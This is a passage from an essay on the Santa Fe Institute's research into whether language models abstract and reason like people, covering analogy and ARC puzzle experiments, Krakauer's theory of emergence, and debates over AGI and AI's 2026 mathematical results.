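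On the simplest problems, people's scores stayed roughly level as the alphabets got stranger, while the models' scores fell. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 percent of these problems right, GPT-3 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. The gap narrowed on harder problems, which added a further change such as reversing the order of the letters. With one such change, people got only 36 percent right and GPT-4 got 27 percent, so the evidence for robust human abstraction comes mainly from the easy problems.

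Lewis and Mitchell also tested puzzles in which a three-by-three table of digits has one cell missing. Moving the gap from its usual corner cut GPT-4's score from 81 to 48 percent but did not lower people's scores. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to either, so the models were fragile to some unfamiliar changes but not all.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already answered an earlier version of the letter experiments. They argued that an invented alphabet tests something besides analogy, because the solver has to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list, and LLMs were known to be bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in an invented alphabet, but that is easier than tracking several letters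 at once. I think Webb and his colleagues have a fair point, because a pupil who sets up a problem correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake has still understood it.

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Stevenson, Pafford, Mitchell and colleagues compared models with 42 children aged seven to nine at a Dutch school. The models and children got five short problems in the Latin alphabet, then matching ones in Greek letters and in a made-up list of symbols, which the experimenters described to the children as secret code.

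| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children's scores did not depend on the alphabet. When Stevenson and colleagues tested the rules one at a time, the models could double a symbol in any alphabet, which takes no knowledge of its order, but they had trouble stepping backwards or skipping a symbol. This suggests that the models had not carried over the idea of an alphabet as an ordered list.

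The experimenters also capped each answer at 10 tokens, the short chunks of text that LLMs read and write. The models therefore couldn't write out intermediate steps, as reasoning models do. Neither letter-string study included a reasoning model. Both studies are good evidence of how LLMs performed in 2024 when they answered immediately, but they provide little evidence of how a model performs when it can work through a problem first.

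### Right answers from the wrong rules

Once models scored as well as people, Mitchell's group stopped relying on scores. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from cognitive science, which distinguishes performance, the score a subject gets on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is supposed to measure. The researchers gave the 480 ConceptARC grids to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each for the rule as well as the answer.

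With the grids as text, o3 solved 77.1 percent, Gemini 66.0 percent and Claude 60.2 percent. People solved 73.0 percent. The human figure comes from the 2023 experiment. It is lower than the earlier 91 percent because the earlier figure counted a grid as solved if any of three guesses was right, while the new one counts only the first guess, and the models also got only one.

When the models had to work from images, their scores fell to between 4 and 6 percent. Letting them write Python code, which they often used to analyse the picture, raised o3's score to 29.2 percent but barely helped the other two.

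The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three kinds. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the example pairs in some other way, and an incorrect rule does not fit them. The puzzle with the disappearing shapes produced all three. One person gave the intended rule, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude's was much the same. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This unintended rule fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which did not fit the examples.

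With text input and Python available, o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27 percent of its correct answers. Gemini's share was about the same, and Claude's was 19 percent. Beger and colleagues report 7 percent for people, but nearly a fifth of the human explanations were too vague to classify. Excluding those raises the human share to 9 percent, which is the fairer comparison and still a third of o3's.

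On images, by contrast, o3's score made it look worse at abstraction than it was. It stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of the grids but produced the right answer for only 29.2 percent, often because it had misjudged the size of the grid or put a shape slightly out of place. Webb made much the same argument about counting, and here Mitchell's own group accepts it.

These findings depend on the rule a model writes down being the one it used. Krakauer had warned in 2023 that a model would make up such an account. The researchers found that the stated rule matched the answer grid more than 90 percent of the time, which supports the assumption, though a model could still have found the answer first and fitted a rule to it. They also gave the models 48 of the grids three times, and a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 percent of cases.

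In a smaller experiment, the group tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, with symbols such as "&" and "@" in place of the digits. Its scores on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77 and 81 percent in two runs with digits to 63 and 67 percent with symbols. The model had evidently relied on the digits, probably because it was trained on similar puzzles. But the average person scores about 64 percent on this set, so GPT-5.2 still roughly matched people when given symbols.

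### Clever Hans and the six principles

In a keynote at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, Mitchell proposed that AI researchers learn from psychologists who study babies and animals, since those subjects can't explain themselves either. Her cautionary example was Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A panel of experts found no trickery. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and the horse failed. It had been watching for the tiny movements people made when it reached the right number of taps.

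Mitchell offered six principles, summarized here. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to attribute human traits to machines. They should doubt their favourite explanation and run control experiments that could refute it, as Pfungst did. They should vary the problems to see whether an ability carries over, and distinguish performance from competence. They should study a system's mistakes as closely as its successes. They should also repeat one another's experiments and publish negative results.

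Her group's own work does well on most of these but less well on controls. For instance, nobody gave people the ConceptARC puzzles as rows of digits, and people might also start sorting shapes by colour number if they had only digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that they were questioning the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction. That reply is sound, but it leaves open how much of the difference between people and models comes from the difference between pictures and digits.

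### Five uses of one rule

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than answer one question. Beger, Yi and Mitchell built a test on this idea in *PotARCin*, released in September 2026. The name plays on "Potemkin understanding", Marina Mancoridis and colleagues' 2025 term for when models answer questions about a concept correctly but fail at closely related ones that a person would get right.

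The test asks for five things. For the puzzle with the disappearing shapes, a model would have to:

- write a program that removes the top and bottom shapes from any grid
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that contains a mistake
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

A model passes a puzzle only if it succeeds at all five. The researchers used 400 public ARC puzzles and wrote 50 new ones.

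| | Public puzzles: usual answer | Public puzzles: all five uses | New puzzles: usual answer | New puzzles: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

On the public puzzles, the drop from the usual score is between 25 and 52 percentage points. Much of the drop occurs because a model that must pass all five parts has more chances to fail. GPT-5.4 passed the individual parts between 74 and 85 percent of the time. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed all five parts on 34 percent of the puzzles, but it passed them all on 47 percent.

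Beger and colleagues ran a control on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed. Testing five different uses once each exposed a failure 25.5 percent of the time, while testing a single use five times exposed one 20.2 percent of the time. Varying the use therefore exposed failures only about five percentage points more often, and most of the failures found in this comparison came from ordinary unreliability.

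The most striking claim is that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got one of the other parts wrong, the researchers found that the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21 percent of the time. I don't think this figure shows much, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. It matters more how often a model that had written a correct program got another part wrong. From the paper's counts, that was about 9 percent of the answers on the public puzzles and 24 percent on the new ones. The model also answered each part in a fresh session, so it didn't have its program in its context when it gave the conflicting answer.

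The 24 percent is probably still a weakness, since a person who can state a rule exactly probably misapplies it less than a quarter of the time. But nobody has tested people on the five uses. The researchers showed each new puzzle to at least one colleague, usually two or three, and kept it if someone found the usual answer. Many people who see a rule at once could not write a Python program for it, so people might also score low on all five uses together.

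Another limit is that the researchers generally ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money, although Claude had a large thinking budget. When they switched Claude's thinking off, its score on all five uses fell from 38 to 22 percent, so more thinking might raise the other models' scores.

### What the models represent

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (November 2026) looked inside models, which none of these earlier experiments had done. The team included two of the Santa Fe researchers. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Each puzzle has three example pairs and ten test grids. The pretrained models they tested were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and most were much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

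The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent of the puzzles. PotARCin found the same inconsistency, but its use of five different tasks complicated the result. Bad puzzles probably don't explain the inconsistency, because at least one of the models solved all ten grids in 69 percent of them.

Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen's internal activity just after it had processed the three examples. They tested whether puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, produce more similar activity than puzzles that call for different ones. A random pattern would score 50 percent on this measure. In the middle layers the score reached 73 percent, and it hardly fell when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. Grouping the puzzles by the 16 human concepts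 gave a weaker result, 64.5 percent.

Mitchell and Krakauer asked in 2022 whether LLMs build anything like human concepts. On these grid puzzles, LLMs seem to build abstractions, but organise them more by what to do to an object than by ideas such as "inside and outside". The researchers have not shown that the model uses these groupings to solve puzzles. To test this, someone would have to alter the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change.

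### Lesser or only different?

An unhumanlike rule is not necessarily worse. AI systems proved open conjectures in 2026, and people don't think less of a proof because a human would have found a different one. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that unhumanlike patterns can be welcome in science, and that a rule is not incorrect just because it is unintended.

Their data do suggest that such rules lead to more wrong answers. Both kinds of rule fitted all the examples, but when o3 worked on text with Python, its intended rules gave the right answer for the new grid about 96 percent of the time and its unintended rules only about 55 percent, as calculated from their percentages. The designers wrote the answer key with their own rule in mind, so any other rule starts at a disadvantage, and in a puzzle with only a few examples the "right" rule is partly a matter of human convention. But people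 mostly find that rule without being told, and a system that works with people needs to find it too.

Clever Hans had a real ability, but it was useless for sums because it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. BERT's score vanished in much the same way when researchers removed the telltale words. GPT-5.2 lost only about 14 points when the digits changed, which looks more like a real but less dependable ability than a trick.

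It is not known how far this applies to the best current systems. The sorting of rules covers only models from 2025, the newest models in PotARCin are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and none of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5. The images would be a good place to start testing these newer models, because the gap between people and models was widest there in both 2023 and 2025.

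## Krakauer's theory of intelligence, and the institute's answer to AGI claims (2024 to 2026)

Mitchell's experiments examine how a model reaches its answers, and Krakauer has a theory of why that matters. He thinks intelligence means solving problems with little effort, so a machine that solved every problem through enormous effort would be very capable but not intelligent.

### More with less

In a 2015 interview with Nautilus, Krakauer defined intelligence as finding very simple solutions to complex problems. He suggested that people recognise it when they tell someone, "You made that look effortless!" He described ignorance as a shortage of data, which cleverness cannot make up for, and stupidity as following a rule that does not improve with more data and may even make a wrong answer more likely.

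On these definitions a person can know a great deal without being intelligent, and Krakauer thinks that admirers of LLMs confuse knowledge with intelligence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, a July 2025 episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, he argued that intelligence means doing more with less, by solving new problems from limited information, whereas LLMs need astounding amounts of data to do less. In a September interview, *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era*, he denied that LLMs are intelligent at all.

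The comparison with people is not quite fair, because evolution has shaped the brain a newborn starts with over hundreds of millions of years, while an LLM's training starts from random numbers. Krakauer has acknowledged that LLMs never went through this selection for efficiency. If evolution counts as part of a person's training, people look much less efficient.

### What counts as emergence

Krakauer's fullest statement is *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a paper for the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* written with Mitchell and the neuroscientist John Krakauer of Johns Hopkins University. The three point out that AI researchers took the word "emergence" from complexity science and changed its meaning, using it for abilities that small models lack and larger ones acquire, often suddenly. Most of the roughly 100 papers that Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025)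 surveyed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* used the word this way.

In complexity science, emergence is the appearance of large-scale order that one can describe without tracking the small parts. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts a river's flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without the position and momentum of every molecule. Krakauer and his co-authors call this replacement of details by summary variables "coarse-graining". They require any claim of emergence to show at least this, but they don't require the order to appear suddenly.

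They list five signs of emergence, and expect at least some of them to be present:

- adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description
- the system changes abruptly into a new organisation, as water does when it freezes
- the system compresses its information and works with the compressed version
- it finds a new "alphabet" of basic elements in which to encode what it meets
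- what it learns on one task lets it solve different ones

Emergence is harder to show in an LLM than in a river. Water molecules are simple and alike, so the order in a river has to come from how they interact. Training adjusts each of an LLM's billions of parameters to fit texts that are already full of human knowledge. If training simply put an ability there, that is closer to programming than to emergence. Systems that learn or evolve can still show emergence, as flocks of birds do, but Krakauer and colleagues think a claim that they do needs evidence of what is happening inside them.

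On a test of three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. The scoring makes this rise look more sudden, because a sum counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its score is then *p*<sup>3</sup>, and the three scores correspond to a *p* of about 22, 43 and 93 percent.

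The largest model is also more than 13 times the size of the middle one, which is only about twice the size of the smallest. Accuracy on single digits rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size from the smallest model to the middle one, and by about 13 from the middle one to the largest, so on these assumptions there was no leap. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo showed that several supposedly sudden abilities look gradual when researchers use a smoother measure, though others doubt that this holds for all of them.

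Even a real leap in ability would not be enough to show emergence. A program with one missing part may fail completely and then work perfectly once a programmer supplies it, and nobody would call that emergence. To show that a network's ability to add is emergent, researchers would have to look inside it and find, for instance, that it had switched from memorised sums to carrying digits, so that a short description of carrying predicted what its billions of parameters would do.

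The paper's best candidate for emergence is OthelloGPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, which Krakauer and his co-authors count as possible emergence. They hesitate because another study described the internal board as a large "bag of heuristics", and because they see only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves. The grid-puzzle study of November 2026 found that a model's internal activity groups puzzles by the operation they call for. This is a step towards the evidence they want, but it also lacks strong evidence that the model uses the grouping to solve the puzzles.

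This is a sensible rule for using a scientific term, but it helps little with forecasting. The paper concedes that no theory yet distinguishes the tasks LLMs can master just by getting larger from those that would require a new internal organisation.

### Calculators and mathematicians

An LLM that met these conditions would have what Krakauer and his co-authors call an emergent capability. They reserve "emergent intelligence" for a system that uses its coarse-grained concepts to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. A calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it cannot draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician is usually poor at calculation but can apply a few ideas to many problems. Physicists did this when they applied the inverse-square law to gravity, electricity and sound, which all weaken with the square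 of the distance.

By that standard, a model that had learned to carry digits would have a capability. It would show some intelligence if it then applied the same idea, without further training, to adding hours and minutes, where one carries at 60.

They also stress how quickly people learn from being told something. Monkeys and people can both learn through long trial and error which symbols go together in which context, and both end up with a similar pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. A person who hears the rule can reach that pattern in minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated this in an LLM. The example is odd, because people routinely use a sentence of instruction to change what an LLM does. No experiment has shown that such an instruction reorganises the model's internal activity in a comparable way, but it may still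 do so.

The strongest objection to the theory is that results matter more than how few resources were used to get them. A patient who needs a new drug, for example, has no reason to care whether its discovery was elegant. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, argues for judging AI by what it does and not by what it "is". The economics blogger Noah Smith makes a related case about science in *A golden age of science is coming* (2026). Researchers had worried that each new discovery takes more people than the last, and Smith answers that AI can do things that human researchers can't, even in groups.

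Krakauer and his co-authors partly concede this, writing that every elegant algorithm has a brute-force alternative that does the job, and that some problems may require brute force. So the theory cannot predict what machines will be unable to do. A machine that did all human intellectual work by brute force would be AGI in the ordinary sense but unintelligent by Krakauer's definition. Elegant methods still have practical value, since brute force uses more energy and a system that uses a few general ideas ought to cope better with unfamiliar problems. Mitchell's experiments with strange alphabets and altered puzzles test the second of these claims.

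### The abacus and the calculator

Krakauer has worried for a decade about how machines affect human thinking. In *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (Nautilus, 2016), he divided the tools people think with into two kinds. "Complementary" tools, such as the abacus, the slide rule and the map, train their users. An expert abacus user can eventually work with an imagined one. "Competitive" tools, such as the calculator and satellite navigation, do the work for the user, and people who lose them are no better off than when they started. He put machine-learning systems in this second group. He feared "an aggressive App, imperfect and partial, that diminishes autonomy" more than HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

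The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology think tank, found these definitions imprecise and tried to sharpen them. Someone with a calculator can quickly multiply 1,237 by 456, but the calculator doesn't show its method, so the user has no method to repeat mentally once it is gone.

By 2025 Krakauer was calling this loss of mental ability the greatest threat from AI, ahead of existential risk. Mitchell shares the concern but does not rank it as he does. She credits it to Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of the chatbot Eliza, who warned decades ago that people would hand too much of their thinking and control to computers.

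Krakauer applies the distinction to tools, but it should apply to how people use them. In a November 2026 essay, he praises chess engines as coaches that have sharpened grandmasters' play. That makes them complementary, although the strongest ones are machine-learning systems. A student can have a chatbot explain a proof step by step or have it write the homework. The worry is reasonable in the second case, but to rank it above extinction, Krakauer would also need an argument that extinction is unlikely.

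### What would AGI be?

Mitchell distrusts announcements of AGI partly because people mean such different things by the term. In "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence", an essay in *Science* in March 2024, she wrote that many AI researchers think of intelligence as the ability to optimise for a goal, which a machine could have in ever larger amounts, while scientists who study people and animals tend to see it as a set of abilities suited to a particular body and way of life.

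In a March 2026 interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), Mitchell agreed with LeCun that people aren't very general either. She thought their generality comes more from living in societies than from individual brains. She did not think LLMs yet had the "world models" that people use to deal with novelty. But she called herself "agnostic" on whether intelligence requires a body, a softer position than in her 2021 paper on the four fallacies.

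The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel support her on one point. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they reject the idea of a single scale on which AI overtakes people, and expect machines to be better than people at some things and worse at others.

But if AGI has no agreed meaning, sceptics cannot say that it is far away, as Mitchell did in 2019. Duraisamy avoids this problem by defining AGI as jagged expert-level competence across many cognitive tasks, and says that AI has met this definition. Critics may find the definition too generous, but they can check whether AI meets it.

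Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review concentrates on the evidence companies offer. Her title comes from Andrej Karpathy, who used "jagged intelligence" in 2024 to describe AI's mixture of brilliance and incompetence (O'Toole, *Phrase*, 2026). One of her examples is an arithmetic problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Researchers at Apple added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but models did substantially worse on problems with such irrelevant details. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

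Her argument about jobs depends less on any particular model. Companies test AI on separate tasks, but someone with a job has to see how tasks fit together and adapt when circumstances change. There is a shortage of radiologists in 2026, although the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them because machines would outdo them within five years.

### The proofs of 2026

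AI's results in mathematics are the hardest for the sceptics to explain. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described the paper that month in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?"

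These results are awkward for Krakauer's theory because some of them have the economy he admires. The local smoothing result also implies two other central conjectures. The emergence paper praises mathematicians for this kind of unification, quoting Henri Poincaré's remark that mathematics is "the art of giving the same name to different things". Five pages is also a short answer to a question that people had failed to settle for decades. Krakauer could reply that the search behind a proof may have been very wasteful even if the proof is elegant. But human mathematicians also make many failed attempts, and people don't think less of a theorem because of them.

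On July 23, 2026, Mitchell discussed an earlier AI success in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* AI had solved the unit distance problem, one of many left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by combining two areas of mathematics in a new way. The host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, reminded her that five years earlier she had said machines couldn't transfer their brilliance to another domain. She answered that she had been talking about a program that played a single Atari game. Companies now train LLMs on nearly everything, so "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything", and she did not know how to apply the idea of transfer to them. Her answer is candid, but it also means that success in mathematics can no longer count against her original claim.

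She did call the solution creative. It reminded her of a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left a person to find the few good ones. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new system had tried and how it identified the right one. The comparison with Lenat's program looks weaker since the autumn, when OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof. A day later the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

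Mitchell also wondered whether mathematics might be like chess, where Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 led to little progress in other fields. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software. Her better argument is that mathematics is unusual in having proofs, whereas much of physics and biology consists of open-ended questions that nobody has yet formulated well.

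Evidence from software supports both sides. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. Their success was uneven in the way Mitchell describes, at 79 percent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for those that involved writing code to serve models to users. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do from end to end. With a month of the 12 left, that looks unlikely. But OpenAI's overall rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so it gives little reason to think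 software engineers' jobs are safe.

Mitchell doesn't sound complacent herself. She told Strogatz that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human data could take AI this far. Her son, who is doing a doctorate in machine learning, fears that AI will soon do all the research in the field, and she said she would be worried too at his age.

### If machines outdo scientists

Krakauer responds to the possibility that machines will outdo scientists by asking what science is for. He had already raised the question in an essay, quoted by Mind Matters (2020), on the choice between prediction, which satisfies our desires, and understanding, which satisfies our curiosity. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), published on November 19, he and his SFI colleague Christopher Kempes suppose that machines will solve every useful problem faster than people. They compare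 this to aliens landing with all the answers. People would have to learn to communicate with the aliens, might need generations to absorb what they knew, and would have plenty to do.

Their other examples are activities that survived the arrival of better machines. More people play chess than ever, although no human will again match the best engines. A Bugatti can cover a marathon course in about 12 minutes, and nobody thinks less of Sebastian Sawe for taking 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds to run it. Swiss watchmakers nearly went out of business when cheap quartz watches proved more accurate, then recovered by making ever more intricate mechanical ones.

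The examples show that people would still want to do science, but not that anyone would pay for it on the present scale. Chess has spectators and fine watches have rich buyers, but governments fund laboratories largely for the medicines and technology they produce, and Kempes and Krakauer accept that usefulness is a good reason to invest. Krakauer has also moved to a position that is easier to defend. In 2023 he doubted that LLMs could apply what they had learned to a truly new problem. The 2026 essay defends the value of human understanding, a claim that no machine's success could refute.

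Others put less weight on understanding. Mitchell recalled that when she asked a panel of well-known scientists whether AI would contribute to human understanding of the world, she was asked in return why they should care. The physicist Sara Walker defends scientists on different grounds in Noema's *The Death Of The Scientist*. She argues that automation seems inevitable if science is a fixed method, but that historically scientists have made their discoveries first and worked out the method afterwards.

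### The institute's programmes and its dissenters

SFI now studies whether people will be able to follow what machines discover. Santa Fe Institute's *Proofs and reasons* describes an October 2026 meeting on how people understand mathematical proofs, the first of three and partly funded by the John Templeton Foundation. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University, an external professor at SFI and one of the organisers, said that three years earlier machines were proving theorems from undergraduate textbooks, and that they now prove ones "at the absolute outer edge of human possibility".

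Public agencies, charities, a private donor and an AI company have funded SFI's work on AI. The US National Science Foundation funded a project on the foundations of intelligence, which held the 2021 workshop where Mitchell presented her four fallacies. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the emergence paper, for which Krakauer also received support from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and Mitchell from Sandia National Laboratories.

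Daniel Tierney, an SFI trustee, is paying for the current Nature of Intelligence project and its six meetings. Mitchell and John Krakauer devoted the third meeting, from March 31 to April 2, 2026, to AGI. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), the participants disagreed on some points but agreed that many discussions of AGI rest on an idea of intelligence that people who study natural minds don't necessarily focus on. This is a mild conclusion, since companies can focus on a different idea of intelligence without being wrong. The participants plan to write a position paper.

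The institute's clearest dissenter is Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, an external professor who had credited LaMDA with real understanding. In October 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig published the essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" in *Noema*. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of Agüera y Arcas's later book, notes that virtually all commentators in 2024 thought AGI had not yet arrived.

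In September 2026 he helped organise an SFI meeting on symbiogenesis, the evolutionary process in which separate organisms merge into a new form of life. All complex cells descend from one such merger, in which one simple cell took in another. The sociologist James Evans of the University of Chicago, another external professor and co-organiser, said in Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* that AI may be more than a tool and may "in some sense" become part of people. The organisers think that AI systems, like living things, learn and even have agency, which puts them at odds with Mitchell. Google, which employs two of the four organisers, paid for part of the meeting.
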